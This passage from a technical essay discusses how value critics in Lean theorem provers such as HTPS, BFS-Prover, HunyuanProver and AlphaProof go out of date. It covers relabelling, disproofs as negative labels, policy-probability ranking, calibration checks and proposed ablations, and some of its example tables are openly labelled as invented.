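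Some labels need refreshing more than others. A proof remains valid however the policy changes, so a label of 1 for "provable" can stay. A label that gives the proof's length may need lowering if the prover can now find a shorter proof. A label of 0 for "invalid" is worth checking, because the earlier policy may have failed to sample the right tactic.

Relabelling takes a lot of compute because each goal needs a search. A full pass over one million stored goals, at 500 expansions each, would take 500 million expansions, enough for 100,000 searches on new theorems at 5,000 expansions each. The actual total could be lower, since one search also produces labels for the subgoals it visits. Developers could save more compute by starting with goals whose stored label differs most from the critic's current score. They would still need to include some random goals, because the label and the score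 may both be wrong in the same direction.

Relabelling corrects scores that are outdated because the prover has improved, but it doesn't add new goals. The critic can learn about unfamiliar states only from new searches.

HTPS drops its oldest examples once a queue is full, which takes less compute than relabelling them but removes correct labels along with outdated ones. For example, a queue of 100,000 goals might contain 20 proved goals from an unusual kind of induction. If the policy stops using that kind of induction, all 20 will be gone after another 100,000 examples, even though their labels are still right, and the critic may get worse at scoring such goals. If HTPS instead kept every proved goal and dropped only the others, the share of positive labels would keep growing, and the critic could start to overestimate the chance that a goal can be proved.

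Discarding data can help the policy. After the twelfth version of HunyuanProver, its developers removed some of the data from before the eighth version, mostly proofs of easy theorems, and accuracy rose. *MPS-Prover* reports that removing about 40% of its training data did no harm. But a critic might still need easy goals, because it has to recognise when a proof is nearly finished.

### Proving that a goal is false

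Searching again for a proof of a false goal can't find one, and it may not produce a reliable negative label either. A proof that the goal is false would justify that label, but the prover has to negate the right statement.

If the goal is n < 5 for an arbitrary natural number n, the prover can't prove either n < 5 or n ≥ 5, because neither holds for every n. It can prove that n < 5 fails for some n, such as 7.

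If the hypotheses contradict each other, as x > 0 and x < 0 do, every conclusion follows from them, so both a goal and its opposite have proofs. The prover therefore has to prove the negation of the whole statement, which means showing that some values of the variables satisfy all the hypotheses and make the conclusion false.

Once the kernel accepts a proof of a goal's negation, the goal itself can't be proved (assuming that Lean's logic is consistent). Its label of 0 is then as reliable as the label of 1 for a proved goal, and it can't go out of date because it doesn't depend on the policy or the search budget. This would help with false goals such as x = x + 1, which HTPS may never mark invalid but which the prover can refute by setting x to 0.

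Disproofs would still leave gaps in the critic's data. A program can quickly refute some false goals by trying small numbers, but others may be as hard to refute as a difficult theorem is to prove. Most of the critic's certain negatives would therefore come from goals that are easy to refute. Developers with a limited budget could try to disprove goals that the critic scores highly but that several searches have failed to prove, because a reliable label of 0 would correct the critic most on those goals.

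AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, and its critic trains on the successful disproofs, though apparently not as negative labels. A disproof is a proof of the negated statement, so it trains the critic to predict the length of that proof, not to recognise that the original statement is unprovable. The critic predicts the number of remaining tactics, which has no natural value for "impossible", although developers could assign unprovable goals the maximum value.

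InternLM2.5-StepProver removes disproved statements from the pool of theorems that the prover works on. This saves search time, but Wu and colleagues don't describe using those statements as labels for the critic. Disproved theorems would also give the critic few examples of the false goals that arise during a search after a bad tactic. To get those, the prover would have to attempt disproofs during the search too.

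### Ranking states by the policy's own probabilities

BFS-Prover has no critic to go out of date. Its best-first search ranks a state by the probabilities that the policy gave to the tactics leading there. If the search reached the state by L tactics with probabilities p₁ to p_L, its score is:

(log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L^α

The constant α, from 0 to 1, sets how strongly the score penalizes depth. When α is 0, the score is the total log-probability, the same score that kept GPT-f's searches shallow before it had a critic. When α is 1, the score is the average log-probability per tactic, so a deep state can rank as high as a shallow one.

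This ranking can also mislead a search. Suppose a theorem's proof must start with a tactic to which the policy gives a probability of only 0.05, while another branch consists of pointless rewrites with probability 0.9 each. The table shows how long the pointless branch must grow before the state reached by the right tactic ranks first, ignoring all other branches.

| α | Pointless tactics before the search switches |
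|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 809 |
| 1 | It never switches |

The policy's probabilities are always up to date, but they measure how likely the policy is to write a tactic, not how likely the tactic is to lead to a proof. Training on successful proofs can make familiar tactics even more probable and push useful but unusual ones further down the ranking.

BFS-Prover also trains its policy on errors reported by Lean, using direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred tactic more likely relative to a rejected one for the same state. This should reduce invalid tactics, but Lean reports no error for a valid tactic that does not lead to a proof.

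BFS-Prover solved 72.95% of the miniF2F test problems without a critic. HunyuanProver solved 68.4% with its distance critic, and InternLM2.5-StepProver solved 65.9% with its own critic. A prover can therefore do well without a critic, but these results don't show whether a critic would improve BFS-Prover, because the three systems also differ in training data and search budgets.

HunyuanProver offers a better comparison because it tests the same policy with and without a trained critic. Without one, the prover ranks states by the average log-probability of the tokens in a tactic. The table gives the share of miniF2F test problems solved by three versions of the prover.

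| Version | Best-first search, policy probability | Best-first search, distance critic | Tree search, critic of provability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 61.07% | Not reported | 62.29% |
| 14 | 62.70% | 65.57% | 66.39% |
| 16 | 64.75% | 68.44% | Not reported |

With the distance critic, search solved 7 more problems using version 14 of the policy and 9 more using version 16. It also found more long proofs, although it took more steps on some of the easiest theorems. The last column is harder to interpret because both the search method and the critic changed. Two policy versions are too few to tell whether the distance critic's benefit grows or shrinks as the policy changes.

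A policy trained without a critic can also plateau. Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search* that progress levelled off in BFS-Prover-V2, the successor to BFS-Prover. They attribute this to the policy settling into a particular style of proof, which made it good at some problems but less able to find new approaches to others.

Each round of training ran about 10 million searches on a collection of some 3 million problems. To limit overfitting, Xin and colleagues left out tactics that the policy already found very likely, since it had little to learn from them. They also left out very unlikely tactics, which were often needlessly complicated. When progress still stalled, they reset the prover as follows:

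1. The current prover solves all the problems from earlier rounds again, often with shorter proofs.
2. A stricter filter removes many more of the tactics in those proofs.
3. The remaining data replace the old training set, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on them.

The first step resembles Reanalyse, but it refreshes the policy's training examples instead of a critic's labels. After each reset, the prover's miniF2F score dropped for a while, then rose above its previous peak. The resets probably helped, but they changed the proofs, the filter and the starting weights together, so we can't tell from the training curve which change mattered. Wolf and colleagues also found restarting the policy reliable in their experiments with reward models.

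BFS-Prover-V2's final scores, 95.08% on miniF2F and 41.4% on ProofNet, were achieved with a planner, a general-purpose language model that breaks a theorem into smaller statements for several copies of the prover to work on. The system also used a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, than the original BFS-Prover, which scored 72.95% on miniF2F. The difference between the two miniF2F scores therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the resets. The training curve is better evidence for that effect because it tracks the prover alone.

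### Writing the whole proof at once

Provers that write a complete proof before Lean checks it, such as Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2, don't need a critic to choose among goals. But Xin and colleagues point out that these provers can't respond to the intermediate states of their proofs. They can also write a lot of text for a proof that fails. In tests by Li and colleagues, Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote an average of about 10,100 tokens per attempt on PutnamBench.

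Their 2026 comparison lists these results on PutnamBench:

| Prover | Parameters | Attempts or other budget | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph | Undisclosed | $1,400 | 668 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Undisclosed | Measured in days | 581 |
| Goedel-based repair prover, with critic | 32 billion | 256 | 110 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, with Lean's error messages | 32 billion | 184 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 1,024 | 47 |
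| Kimina-Prover | 8 billion | 192 | 10 |

Some of the totals may include problems from 2025, which Li and colleagues left out of their own set of 660. Whole-proof provers without a critic are competitive among models of moderate size. With random selection instead of its critic, the repair prover solved 104 problems, which would still have led the 32-billion-parameter group. Much larger systems hold the top places, but the comparison doesn't show whether they use trained critics or how much of their lead comes from bigger models, better planning or more computation.

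### Checking a critic as it ages

Developers who keep a critic need to know how quickly it goes out of date, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a stable way to measure a critic's quality. Their reported accuracy on preference pairs may be hard to compare between rounds because new searches produce new pairs. If those pairs are harder, a better critic could score lower.

A more informative test would compare critics of different ages on the same states. Suppose developers save the critic after rounds 1, 5, 10 and 20. They then draw 500 states at random from the round-20 searches, before any critic has trained on them, and run the round-20 prover once from each state with a fixed budget. They can test all four critics against the results of these 500 searches, and scoring the states takes little extra computation.

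To measure calibration, the developers would group the states by each critic's score and compare the average score in each group with the share that the prover proved. The average difference, weighted by the number of states in each group, is the calibration error. They could also check how often each critic gives a proved state a higher score than an unproved one. The results might look like this invented example:

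| Critic saved after round | Mean score | Share proved | Calibration error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 77% |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 78% |

Here the oldest critic scores most states too low but ranks them almost as well as the newest one does. A simple formula that raises its scores might fix it. If its ranking accuracy had fallen to near 50%, no such formula would help, and the developers would have to retrain it. For a critic that predicts proof length, they could compare its predictions with the lengths of the proofs found, and separately record how often the prover failed.

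A check that takes less compute is to track, throughout training, the critic's mean score and the policy's proof rate on a fixed set of theorems that neither model trains on. If the mean score rises while the proof rate stays flat, the critic's scores are becoming inflated. The critic may be lagging behind the policy if the proof rate rises without a change in the mean score.

The averages can match even when the critic's scores are useless for predicting which theorems the prover can solve. Suppose the critic scores half the theorems at 0.9 and half at 0.1, and the prover solves half of each group. The mean score and the proof rate are both 0.5, but the prover is no more likely to solve a theorem scored 0.9 than one scored 0.1. Comparing the averages takes less work than the calibration test and can give an early warning, but it can't replace that test.

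### Updating the policy and critic separately

None of these checks measures how much updating the critic improves the finished prover. Researchers could measure this by training four versions from the same starting point, with separate networks for the policy and critic. One version would update both networks, one only the policy, one only the critic, and one neither. All four would attempt the same theorems with the same number of expansions, in training and in the final test. Unlike HTPS's test of refresh rates, this would separate the effect of updating the critic from that of updating the policy.

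Suppose the four versions solved these shares of new theorems:

| | Critic frozen | Critic refreshed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy frozen | 50% | 52% |
| Policy refreshed | 58% | 64% |

Refreshing the critic adds 2 points when the policy is frozen and 6 when it is changing. The critic gets extra training data in both cases, so the amount of data alone is unlikely to explain the 4-point difference. That difference would suggest that the critic benefits from keeping up with the policy. If refreshing the critic added 2 points in both cases, there would be little sign that an outdated critic was the problem.

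GPT-f's results can't fill in the lower row of such a table because the version that retrained only the policy had no critic, rather than a frozen one.

Refreshing the critic might improve results by providing better guidance during the final test or by giving the policy better proofs to learn from during training. Researchers could separate these effects by taking the two versions with refreshed policies, one trained with a frozen critic and the other with a refreshed critic, and swapping their critics for the test. If the policy trained with the frozen critic caught up once it had the refreshed critic, the benefit would come mainly from guidance during the test. If it stayed behind, the refreshed critic had probably helped the other policy find more useful proofs during training.

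The test would need many theorems. With miniF2F's 244 test problems, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 3 points. The 4-point effect in the example combines four such rates, so its standard error would be about 6 points if their errors were independent. Testing all four versions on the same problems should reduce this error, but a larger set would help more. With 5,000 theorems, the effect's standard error would be about 1.4 points, again assuming independent errors.

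Training runs also vary by chance, so each version would need several. At the scale of NanoProof's 45-hour run, three runs of each version would take 540 hours on the same hardware, plus extra time to train and run separate networks.
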